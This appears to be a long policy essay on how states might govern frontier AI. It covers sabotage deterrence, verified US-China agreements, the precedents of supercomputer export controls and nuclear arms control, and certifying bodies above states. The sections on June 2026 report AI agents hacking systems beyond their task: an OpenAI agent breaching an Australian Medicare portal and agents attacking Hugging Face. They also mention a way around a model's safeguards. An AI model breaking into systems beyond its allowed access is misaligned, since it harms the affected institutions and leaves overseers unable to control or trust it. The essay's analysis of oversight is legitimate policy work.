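Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI. A rival could begin with spying, secretly spoil a training run with a cyberattack, and in the extreme case bomb a data centre. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the great powers are already in this position, and they want to make it more stable, for instance by building data centres away from cities.

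If the threat works, a state that relaxes its controls to gain a lead must expect to lose that lead, along with some expensive equipment. G therefore shrinks, and the state has less reason to relax its controls. Premise 5 would then hold without an agreement, an inspector or any authority above the two states.

The threat would have to be credible, and critics doubt that it is. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy analyst, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim can respond with devastating force, but it is much less clear when a rival's AI project has gone too far, and sabotage may only delay it. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that if spies underestimate a project, the sabotage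 comes too late, and if they overestimate it, they may start an unnecessary conflict.

Nuclear deterrence also had vague limits and poor intelligence, and a leader who is unsure where the limit lies may stay further away from it. This defense holds to a point, but AI is harder to observe than warheads, as Kissinger and Allison noted, and the step that matters may be a better training method that nobody outside one company has seen.

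The threat also fits premise 5 poorly, because it is aimed at a state that is about to win, while the danger may come from a careless state in second place. A Chinese regulator could relax its tests without bringing China close to dominance, and the United States would then have no reason under MAIM to attack. Sabotage also would not stop people from using model weights that somebody has already published.

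Deterrence also makes accidents more dangerous. Suppose American AI agents attacked a Chinese data centre without orders, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face. If both governments were expecting sabotage, Beijing could easily conclude that Washington had ordered the attack. The incident channel is meant to prevent this misunderstanding, so even deterrence would need at least the second rung of the ladder.

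### A verified agreement between the two

A bilateral agreement addresses the problem more directly, since both states are better off if both are strict. They could, for example, promise that no developer will train a model above a certain size before it passes agreed tests. In the first game, each would still be tempted to cheat, so each needs a way to detect cheating by the other.

Suppose that the only punishment for cheating is that the other state relaxes as well. Let q be the chance that it discovers the cheating in time to respond. At L = 100, a cheat expects 2 if it stays hidden and −7 if the other finds out, while an honest state gets 1. Cheating does not pay when

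2(1 − q) − 7q < 1, or q > 1/9.

An 11 percent chance of discovery would be enough. The same calculation for other values of L gives

q > (5 − 0.04L)/(5 + 0.04L).

| Loss L | Both keep the agreement | One cheats unnoticed | Both lax after discovery | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 67% |
| 50 | 3 | 6 | −1 | 43% |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | −7 | 11% |
| 120 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −9.4 | 2% |

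Governments that fear a catastrophe can therefore accept imperfect inspection, while those that think one very unlikely need very good inspection and are also the least likely to allow the intrusion. This may be why an accident or a convincing test result would do more to bring about an agreement than better inspection technology would.

The calculation depends heavily on detecting cheating in time. If a secret training run gives the cheating state a lead that nobody can overturn, discovering it a month later does not help. The calculation also assumes that the other state can respond only by relaxing its own controls, which makes the world less safe in order to punish one government. Trade sanctions or a halt to chip sales would be better punishments, and the two states could write them into the agreement. China has fewer chips to withhold but could use its export controls on rare earths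 and other minerals.

Anyone who supports an agreement of this kind has to give up the strongest version of the argument, that it is enough for each state to regulate its own developers. Each government would also need commitments from the other and some view into the other's data centres, and it cannot get either by regulating its own companies well.

American and Chinese inspectors could visit each other's sites without an authority above states. Both governments would have consented, neither could overrule the other, and either could withdraw if the other refused to comply. The modest version of the argument therefore still holds, because it rejects only a supranational authority.

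It is harder to say whether two states can do all of this by themselves. Each would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing training methods, and if Chatham House is right, Beijing would not open its developers' models to neutral inspectors either. If engineers could build equipment that confirms the size of a training run and reveals nothing else, the two states might not need neutral inspectors. Someone would still have to settle disputes over suspicious readings, and a joint commission with one vote for each side could deadlock.

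A third competitor would also undermine the agreement. Each state accepts slower progress because the other does, and a frontier developer in France or the Gulf that did not slow down would take the lead they had given up. Either government could then reasonably withdraw. The concentration of computing power makes this unlikely within the next two years, but a lasting agreement would need rules for admitting other states, as some draft treaties that begin with these two already propose.

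## Two earlier technologies led by two states

The United States has shared the lead in a strategic technology with one other state at least twice before, with Japan in supercomputers and with the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. In both cases the two governments made agreements with each other and sought the cooperation of other states. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show how these agreements came under strain.

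### The agreement of 1984

Supercomputers are the fastest computers of their time. Weather forecasters and car makers use them, and so do weapons designers, who can simulate a nuclear explosion instead of setting one off. The American company Cray Research began selling them in the mid-1970s and at first had little foreign competition. The United States and its allies already restricted sales to Communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they had founded in 1949. CoCom members could block one another's exports.

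In the early 1980s Japanese companies became serious competitors. An American refusal to sell had little effect if the buyer could order a similar machine from Japan, so in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, that the agreement supplemented CoCom by covering countries outside the Communist bloc.

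*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study commissioned by the US Commerce and Defense departments, describes how the agreement worked. For the first seven years, officials coordinated exports of about ten named machines, the fastest on the market. They added a new computer once it exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. The US government published no rules and settled the conditions of each sale informally with the few manufacturers.

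Even two allies could disagree about whether both were keeping their promises. According to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998), American companies complained that Japan enforced the guidelines less strictly and let its manufacturers sell where American ones could not. *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), an opinion article in Yomiuri Shimbun by an American opponent of looser controls, maintained that Japan's controls were as strict as America's.

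Johnston judges that the system worked until the mid-to-late 1980s. Supercomputers were large, companies made few of them, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help for a long time, so a government would have had trouble obtaining and running one in secret. Users of today's closed AI models also depend on the supplier, though for a different reason.

The controls also affected a third state, India. In 1987 it wanted to buy a Cray X-MP, but Washington considered the machine too advanced to sell to it, and India settled for a less sophisticated one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. India then developed its own machines. Arquilla (1996), in *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive*, wrote that they performed about twice as well as the best Russian and Chinese computers, and took this as confirmation that excluding a country encourages it to build the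 technology itself. India might have built its own machines anyway, but the refusal gave it another reason to do so.

### The threshold of 1991

In June 1991 the two governments replaced their list with a number. From then on, a supercomputer was a machine that could perform 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Suppose that a Japanese company wanted to sell such a machine to a country that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The sale would have gone through these steps:

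1. The company applied to the Japanese government for a licence.
2. Japan consulted the United States, which had 30 days to review the application.
3. If Japan approved the sale, the buyer had to accept strict safeguards. Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* lists constant monitoring by security staff, audits of what the computer did, and limits on who could use it and which programs they could run.

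American sales followed the same procedure in reverse. The White House announcement (1991) mentions consultation before each sensitive sale but no right of veto. Sales between the two countries needed no such controls. The agreement also did not restrict how fast a computer either country could build or how it could use the computer at home.

The two governments said at the same time that they hoped to make the system more effective by seeking cooperation from several European countries with emerging suppliers. Goodman and colleagues explain that several European companies, which the agreement did not bind, seemed ready to enter the industry. If one of them accepted an order that American and Japanese companies had refused, the buyer would still get the technology and those companies would only lose a sale. The two governments therefore wanted a few more governments to consent to the agreement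 while their own countries were still well ahead, but they did not propose an authority over the participating governments.

### Washington and Tokyo disagree

In September 1993 the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. According to *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, a news report from that month, industry lobbyists had asked for exactly that figure.

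Accounts of what happened next conflict. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the United States raised its threshold on its own, and that Japan protested and stopped at 1,500. Goodman and colleagues write that the United States proposed 2,000, began talks with Japan in October, and had settled on 1,500 by December. Goodman and colleagues are probably right about the American rule, because GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, also gives 1,500 as the American threshold until January 1996.

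In the first version, the agreement failed to keep the two governments to a common rule. In the second, it restrained the United States, because Japan's position kept the threshold a quarter below what the United States wanted. In both versions, the United States announced a looser rule before Japan had accepted it.

Two years later the United States was less willing to compromise. In a July 1995 memo quoted in the Yomiuri Shimbun article, the State Department proposed ending the agreement unless Japan agreed to an "acceptable" threshold. The department also reasoned that the agreement might not be worth keeping if the new threshold was so high that American companies had a near monopoly above it. In October President Clinton announced much looser rules. Arquilla wrote a few months later that the agreement required Japan's assent, but that Japan had contributed nothing to the decision and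 still had not approved it.

Japan could hold back the United States only while Washington thought it needed Japanese cooperation. The two countries were allies and neither wanted hostile states to build better nuclear weapons, but commercial interests still strained their agreement.

### Ordinary processors catch up

Meanwhile, buyers were finding ways to do without supercomputers. One was the cluster, in which many ordinary computers work on parts of a calculation at the same time. IBM advertised that a cluster of its workstations had replaced a Cray X-MP at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. India had been trying to buy the same type of Cray a few years earlier.

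The thresholds rose as ordinary hardware improved.

| Year | Threshold for sensitive buyers (MTOPS) | Hardware on the general market |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | By 1993, some workstations exceeded this |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 4,000–5,000 in mid-1995, by the Stanford estimate |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military users and 7,000 for civilian users in countries such as Russia and China | About 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, by the same study's forecast |
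| 2002 | 190,000 for the same group of countries | 6,500 for a single Itanium processor |

The threshold rose 974-fold from 1991 to 2002, doubling about every 13 months. By 2004 most new desktop computers performed between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. These desktops were 31 to 62 times as powerful as the machines that the United States and Japan had agreed in 1991 to guard around the clock.

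Goodman and colleagues worked out when a threshold still makes sense. Let U be the performance below which governments can no longer control computers, because too many companies make and sell them. Let A be the lowest performance that a dangerous military use requires, counting only uses that need more than U. A threshold T is useful only if

U ≤ T ≤ A.

If T is below U, the rule burdens manufacturers and stops few buyers, and if T is above A, buyers can legally obtain what they need for the dangerous use. In mid-1995 the study put U at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. It found a group of military research uses starting at about 7,000 and a group of military operational uses starting at about 10,000, so a useful threshold still existed. But the study projected that U would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 before 2000. If this projection was right, controls would stop being effective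 against the least demanding research uses within about two years, and against the least demanding operational uses by the end of the decade.

The study concluded that very large machines, which cost over $10 million, would remain controllable and that new uses would require them. A control could also be worthwhile even if it only forced a rival to spend more money and wait longer. Goodman and colleagues nevertheless expected the controls to weaken considerably over time. They recommended a review at least once a year, because manufacturers were releasing new products ever faster and forecasts further ahead were unreliable.

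### Why control weakened

In 1998 GAO criticised the Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence that computers below these levels were uncontrollable. For example, the study suggested that computers became hard to track once manufacturers had sold between 200 and several thousand of them, a very wide range. The study also did not estimate what stricter control would have cost.

GAO's findings suggest that the spread was partly a political choice. Besides the American and Japanese manufacturers, it found one German and one British company, which competed mainly within Europe and whose governments had similar export controls. It concluded that countries such as Russia and China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. Washington let civilian buyers in those countries have machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, so it gave them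 access to computers they could not easily have bought elsewhere. But GAO's finding covers only finished machines, which a buyer who built a cluster did not need.

Accounts also differ on the companies' role. Johnston describes the 1993 decision as a victory for free-trade advocates after vigorous lobbying by the electronics industry. Arquilla doubts that the industry bought its influence, since computer companies gave only $720,000 in the 1994 congressional elections, compared with $15.5 million from agriculture. He thinks Clinton may instead have hoped to win support in California.

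The sources show that cheap processors spread and that Washington loosened its rules, but not how much of the loss of control could have been avoided. They also don't show that the agreement weakened because it had only two members. Mass-produced processors turned out to matter more than the European manufacturers that the two governments worried about in 1991, and ordinary desktops would have passed the threshold of 195 MTOPS even if twenty states had agreed on it.

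A wider agreement might have helped more with enforcement inside third states. After the 1996 changes, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 16 or 17 IBM computers. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million, but the United States could not simply take the computers back. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. China did not allow American officials to check on exported computers until 1998. Even where officials could visit, they could confirm that a computer was in the right building but not what anyone had used it for.

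### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. In July 1996 governments finished negotiating its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Members keep common lists of sensitive goods, report certain sales twice a year, and report within 60 days when they refuse a licence for a particularly sensitive item.

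Wassenaar is voluntary, and no member can overturn another's decision. If the United States refuses to sell a computer to some country, another member may sell the same model there. Wassenaar is therefore weaker than CoCom, which also involved many states but gave its members a veto. CoCom's members accepted the veto when they faced a common enemy, and they gave it up soon after that enemy disappeared.

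In early 1996, Arquilla suggested that states might create something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for information technology. But he warned that knowledge of computing had spread far more widely than knowledge of nuclear weapons, so the political obstacles might be impossible to overcome. A voluntary body can still keep a shared definition up to date, even if it cannot enforce compliance. In 2005, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement approved a new measure of computing power to replace MTOPS, which many in the industry considered outdated.

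### The nuclear plan that failed

The nuclear case began with a proposal for a supranational authority in the strict sense. As *The Path to AI Arms Control* recounts, President Truman's advisers concluded after Hiroshima that only an international body with sole possession of atomic weapons could prevent an arms race. Under their plan, the United States would hand over its weapons and share its secrets, and no state could build weapons or make the material for them. In 1946 Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch also wanted to stop the Security Council's permanent members from vetoing punishments for violators. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, rejected the plan, and three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

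The failure shows that the authority was infeasible in 1946, but not that it was unnecessary. The two countries went on to hold over 60,000 nuclear weapons between them at the peak, and the world's safety depended on neither making a fatal mistake.

The two rivals eventually limited their competition. They agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, which let each check what the other had built. Treaties in 1972 restricted missile defences and slowed the growth in missile launchers. A 1987 treaty abolished intermediate-range missiles, and later ones reduced the arsenals. No authority above the two states enforced these treaties, so either could leave, as the United States did in 2002 when it withdrew from the treaty on missile defences.

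National control also achieved a good deal by itself. Each government had its own reasons to keep its weapons away from terrorists and rogue officers. The United States fitted weapons with electronic locks that prevented their use without the right code. Both governments also saw that the other's weapons endangered them if poorly guarded, so they described their security practices to each other. This is close to Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel".

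### Third states and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union could not stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. Britain and France built their own even though the United States had promised to protect them. The two superpowers concluded that the spread of nuclear weapons threatened both of them and backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. The inspectors check whether these states are diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons.

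The rivals therefore agreed to stop other states from getting the bomb, four years before they agreed to limit their own missiles. The first agreement was easier because other states would forgo nuclear weapons while the United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs. The treaty likewise makes inspections compulsory only for members without nuclear weapons.

By 2023 nine states had nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people had once feared, and 186 countries had pledged under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build them. Kissinger and Allison count this among America's greatest achievements, though Kissinger was not a neutral judge because he helped shape the policy. American promises of protection also helped by persuading some allies not to build their own weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea withdrew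 from the treaty before testing its first weapon.

### How AI compares

| | Supercomputers | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two leaders | Allies | Rivals | Rivals |
| What governments try to control | Large machines | Warheads, missiles and nuclear material | Chips, and models that people can copy |
| Who develops it | Companies | Governments | Companies |
| What the two leaders agreed to restrict | Exports | Their own arsenals, and the spread of weapons to others | Nothing binding so far |
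| How fast it spread | Desktops far exceeded the 1991 threshold within 13 years | Nine states in almost eight decades | Open models are months behind closed ones |

In each row, frontier AI resembles the harder of the two earlier cases or is harder than both. The United States and China are rivals, so they cannot rely on an alliance to settle disputes as Washington and Tokyo could. The nuclear case shows that rivals can agree on limits without an alliance, but the superpowers did so because each feared nuclear war and could check on the other. The United States and China do not yet clearly share such a fear about AI, and they have no way to check on each other that works as well as photographing missile silos by satellite.

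The difference between hardware and software is larger for AI than it was for supercomputers. *High-Performance Computing*, an early-1990s paper by Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian specialists, noted that hundreds of ordinary processors fit in a suitcase, while the software that made them work together was hard to write and still reasonably controllable. Intel's parallel computers were nearly useless without their software. With AI, the position is partly reversed. Governments can still restrict the best chips, which a few companies make, but anyone can copy published model weights, which contain the result of years of expensive work.

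Governments owned their nuclear weapons and could negotiate over them directly. A government that wants to limit AI must first impose limits on companies, which will warn it about lost sales, as computer manufacturers did in 1993. Kissinger and Allison point out that companies locked in competition are certain to give national interests too little weight when they balance risks against rewards.

An agreement on AI would also have to govern more of what happens inside each country than the supercomputer agreement did. American officials could accept or oppose a Japanese sale without entering a Japanese laboratory. Export controls alone would not cover an AI agent that escapes during a test. Soviet-American treaties did restrict what each side had at home, but mostly by limiting objects the other side could count.

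The experience with supercomputer thresholds applies well to AI. The limit of 195 MTOPS was out of date within two years because ordinary machines had exceeded it. A limit on training, such as the 10^26 operations in the FRONTIER Act proposed in the US Congress, will also become outdated as chips get cheaper and algorithms more efficient. Governments that use such a limit should therefore review it at least once a year, as the Stanford study advised for supercomputers.

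A dangerous ability can also spread while the most advanced systems remain under control. The Stanford study noted that governments could no longer control the computing power needed to design a working nuclear bomb, though very fast machines still helped experts refine one. The first bombs had needed only slide rules. Controls on supercomputers could therefore delay better weapons, but control over nuclear material remained the main obstacle to a first one. Published AI models may create a similar situation, in which the United States and China could still control the newest systems, but protection against older ones would depend on other obstacles, such as checks on who buys synthetic DNA.

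The order of the nuclear agreements offers some hope for a deal between Washington and Beijing. They may find it easier to agree to keep dangerous capabilities from everyone else than to slow down themselves. But other states would have good reason to ask what they got in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and eventual disarmament by the nuclear powers, and India still refused to join.

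## What a level above the two states would add

Premise 6 is that controls serving the United States and China also protect everyone else. Two events in June 2026 tested this premise. An AI agent from an American developer broke into an Australian government website, and the US government cut foreigners off from two leading American models.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister,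 Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

The delay was worse than the damage. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament give the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
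| 11 September | The agency that runs Medicare notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email.

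A duty to report would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had had to warn Australia within 72 hours of recording the incident, the warning would have come by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. To catch the break-in sooner, someone would have had to watch the agent while it was running, and Australia had no authority over how OpenAI trained or tested its models. OpenAI has since begun to monitor training in real time. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, it also told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, without waiting for a new Australian law.

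Defenders of premise 6 can reply that the US government has its own reasons to want agents contained, since OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, an American company. An alarm on a training run in California protects Canberra too. This is a good reply about prevention, but it doesn't address how foreign victims are warned. Under American state laws, developers report incidents to American officials, and a foreign victim learns of the danger only if someone chooses to pass the report on.

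### The suspension of foreigners' access

A week before the Medicare breach, the US government issued the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from using them, and it was the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

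The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed worried about a way around the model's safeguards. It said it had seen the technique find only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but other governments had no official explanation to compare with its account.

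Americans lost access too, but they got some of it back sooner. The Commerce Department eased its restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). The early access went to a group of US organisations (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). Foreign users of Fable 5 had to wait until 1 July.

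Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the talks with Anthropic were meant to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. At the government's request, OpenAI then offered its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first to partners the administration had approved. A company in Lyon that depended on one of these models had no say in these decisions, and neither did the French government. A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

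If the danger was real, the order also protected foreigners, because criminals lost access along with everyone else. The order is therefore weaker evidence against premise 6 than the Medicare breach is.

Neither event caused a grave loss, and premise 6 may still hold for dangers that would reach every country. Premise 6 is much less plausible for a danger that could affect only one country outside the United States and China. In June, American controls did not stop an attack on such a country or provide it with a timely warning.

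### What third states can do for themselves

Third states have powers too, and defenders of national control can count them. The EU has the most. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on its market, wherever the developer is based. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) adds that the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, and that it was hiring 38 more people for its AI Office.

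Developers seem to take these powers seriously. Just before the powers took effect, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about recent hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Australia, which had no comparable law, waited until September to be told about the Medicare breach. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI may not have known about that breach in July.

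The AI Office soon used its new powers to make formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

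Three months of legal power had thus given the EU better feedback than Australia had, though it was still not good. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check such claims, for example about the computing power a developer has used.

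The EU's power over its market, like any power of that kind, comes too late when an agent attacks a European server from an American training run. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers also disagree about how far the AI Act reaches.

Other states can influence frontier AI in different ways. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 the British AI Security Institute could test Anthropic's Mythos directly, while the EU still depended on developers to offer access. Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, so it probably got access because of its testers' skill. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make equipment or memory that AI chips require. In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Dada argues that these middle powers should bargain together, because new technology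 could make any one country's contribution unnecessary.

European researchers disagreed after the June suspension about what such bargaining should achieve. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin thought Europe had to build its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that it could compete, and preferred to secure access through contracts tied to data centres and backed by credible trade threats. The Commission's July plan on cybersecurity and AI supports part of Röttger's argument. In it, the Commission acknowledges that most frontier capabilities come from outside the EU, according to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026).

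A small country with no chip industry has hardly any of these levers. The EU has a strong one because its 27 member states have agreed to obey common rules. Citing the EU as evidence that the world needs no authority above the state therefore means relying on such an authority, even if it cannot bind the United States or China.

### The lowest level for each task

Governance above the two states involves at least six jobs, most of which don't need to be done at the highest level. People who argue about it often treat it as one institution with one job.

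| Task | Lowest rung that could do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident information | Dialogue and incident channel, if third states also receive warnings | A warning requires contact, but no power over the other state |
| Setting thresholds | Bilateral agreement | In a dialogue, each host state can still choose a looser limit |
| Verifying what the hosts do | Bilateral agreement with verification | Inspectors need a promise to check and permission to enter |
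| Binding the states of new developers | Club of states | Two states cannot make law for a third, but a club can withhold chips and markets |
| Restraining a host state that refuses | Supranational authority on paper, none in practice | Every lower rung depends on the host's consent |
| Representing third states | International body | A club can still decide over the heads of outsiders |

The planned channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia in June. Australia would have needed American officials to receive OpenAI's report and forward it. They could do that for every affected country without a new institution, though a shared system would save each government from negotiating its own arrangement.

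Better algorithms loosen a fixed limit on training every year. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, governments that want to keep the permitted capability constant must, after t years, have lowered the limit to

T(t) = T₀ / g^t,

where T₀ is today's limit. At g = 3, a limit of 10^25 would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. Two governments could agree on a new number every year, but each revision would give companies another chance to lobby. A permanent technical body could make revisions routine. This makes such a body useful for thresholds without making it necessary.

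American and Chinese inspectors could satisfy their own governments, but other states would have to trust their findings. Those states might reasonably want to check for themselves, especially if the two countries had reason to overlook each other's violations. An international inspectorate would therefore be useful even if bilateral verification worked.

An agreement between two states also gets weaker as developers in other countries catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. It expects that a US-China agreement without worldwide enforcement would fail in the same way, probably in a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore need the help of other countries, above all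 those that supply chips, to bind the states where new developers emerge.

Restraining a host state is the hardest task. Suppose the United States promised not to train models above a certain size and then trained one. A supranational authority could order it to stop, but someone would have to enforce the order. China could impose sanctions and the Netherlands could stop selling chip-making machines, but both could do this without an order. The authority would add a common verdict, so that dozens of governments would not each have to decide whether the United States had broken its promise.

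States can also reach a common verdict by consent, if they agree in advance to accept a panel's findings. The World Trade Organization worked this way until 2019, when its appeals body stopped functioning because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A great power can disable a panel it comes to dislike, but it could also ignore an order from a higher authority. No one has shown that a binding decision would succeed where consent fails, so the modest version of the argument for national control still holds, though the danger remains.

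### Certifying states instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an organisation that would check governments and leave the checking of companies to them. Their scheme has three parts:

1. An International AI Organization sets minimum standards for how a state must oversee its AI developers.
2. It examines each state's oversight and certifies the states that meet the standards.
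3. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell them chips and other inputs.

Aviation already has a similar arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for how states supervise their airlines, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries that fall short. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, so governments enforce its standards through their control of their own airports.

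In Leveson's terms, certification places a controller above national regulators without letting it command them. It sets common standards, verifies that regulators work, and pressures states that try to attract developers with lax rules. States would join to keep their customers and their supply of chips. But the scheme leaves out military AI, and it would have trouble restraining the United States, because if American oversight failed certification, other countries would have to ban products from most of the world's leading developers.

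### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes four institutions that rely on controlling access to advanced chips. The first is national regulation. Developers would first have to notify their government of large training runs, then assess the risks in advance, and perhaps eventually obtain approval before each run. Regulators could also forbid the release of a model that fails independent tests. A company that refused to comply would not be allowed to gather enough chips for a frontier run.

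An International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules and monitor whether states applied them. Belfield expects it to grow out of the existing network of government safety institutes. The institutes would start by testing models, then work out common safeguards, and only later try inspecting data centres. The agency would also promote research and share AI's benefits, which would give countries without AI developers a reason to take part.

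His Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on states by allowing only those whose regulation the agency had certified to import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a registered identity, and auditors would check at random that it was still with its declared owner. The threat of being denied chips is strong against a third state that hopes to build its first frontier developer, but weak against the United States, whose companies design most of them. The agreement could attract China, because the United States already withholds many advanced chips from it, but Washington would have to be willing to sell them once the agency had certified Chinese regulation.

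Belfield's fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together. He thinks it would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or country. There would also be fewer developers, and they would be supervised more closely. But China would be outside the project, and agreements with adversaries come only in the last phase of his plan. Until then, Beijing might well see the project as a larger American competitor in the AI race.

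### From two states outward

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much stricter. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until it can be done safely, which they think may take decades.

Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. It would have prevented the training of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which used about four and five times the limit, respectively.

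Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. This rule supports the ban because a cluster small enough to be exempt would take years to reach the banned amount of training. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. As a rough estimate, sixteen of them running at half that speed would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about two weeks, but would need four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24. Faster formats could halve these times.

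Better algorithms would undermine the limit. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a training run of 10^24 operations three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers as well as chip inspections.

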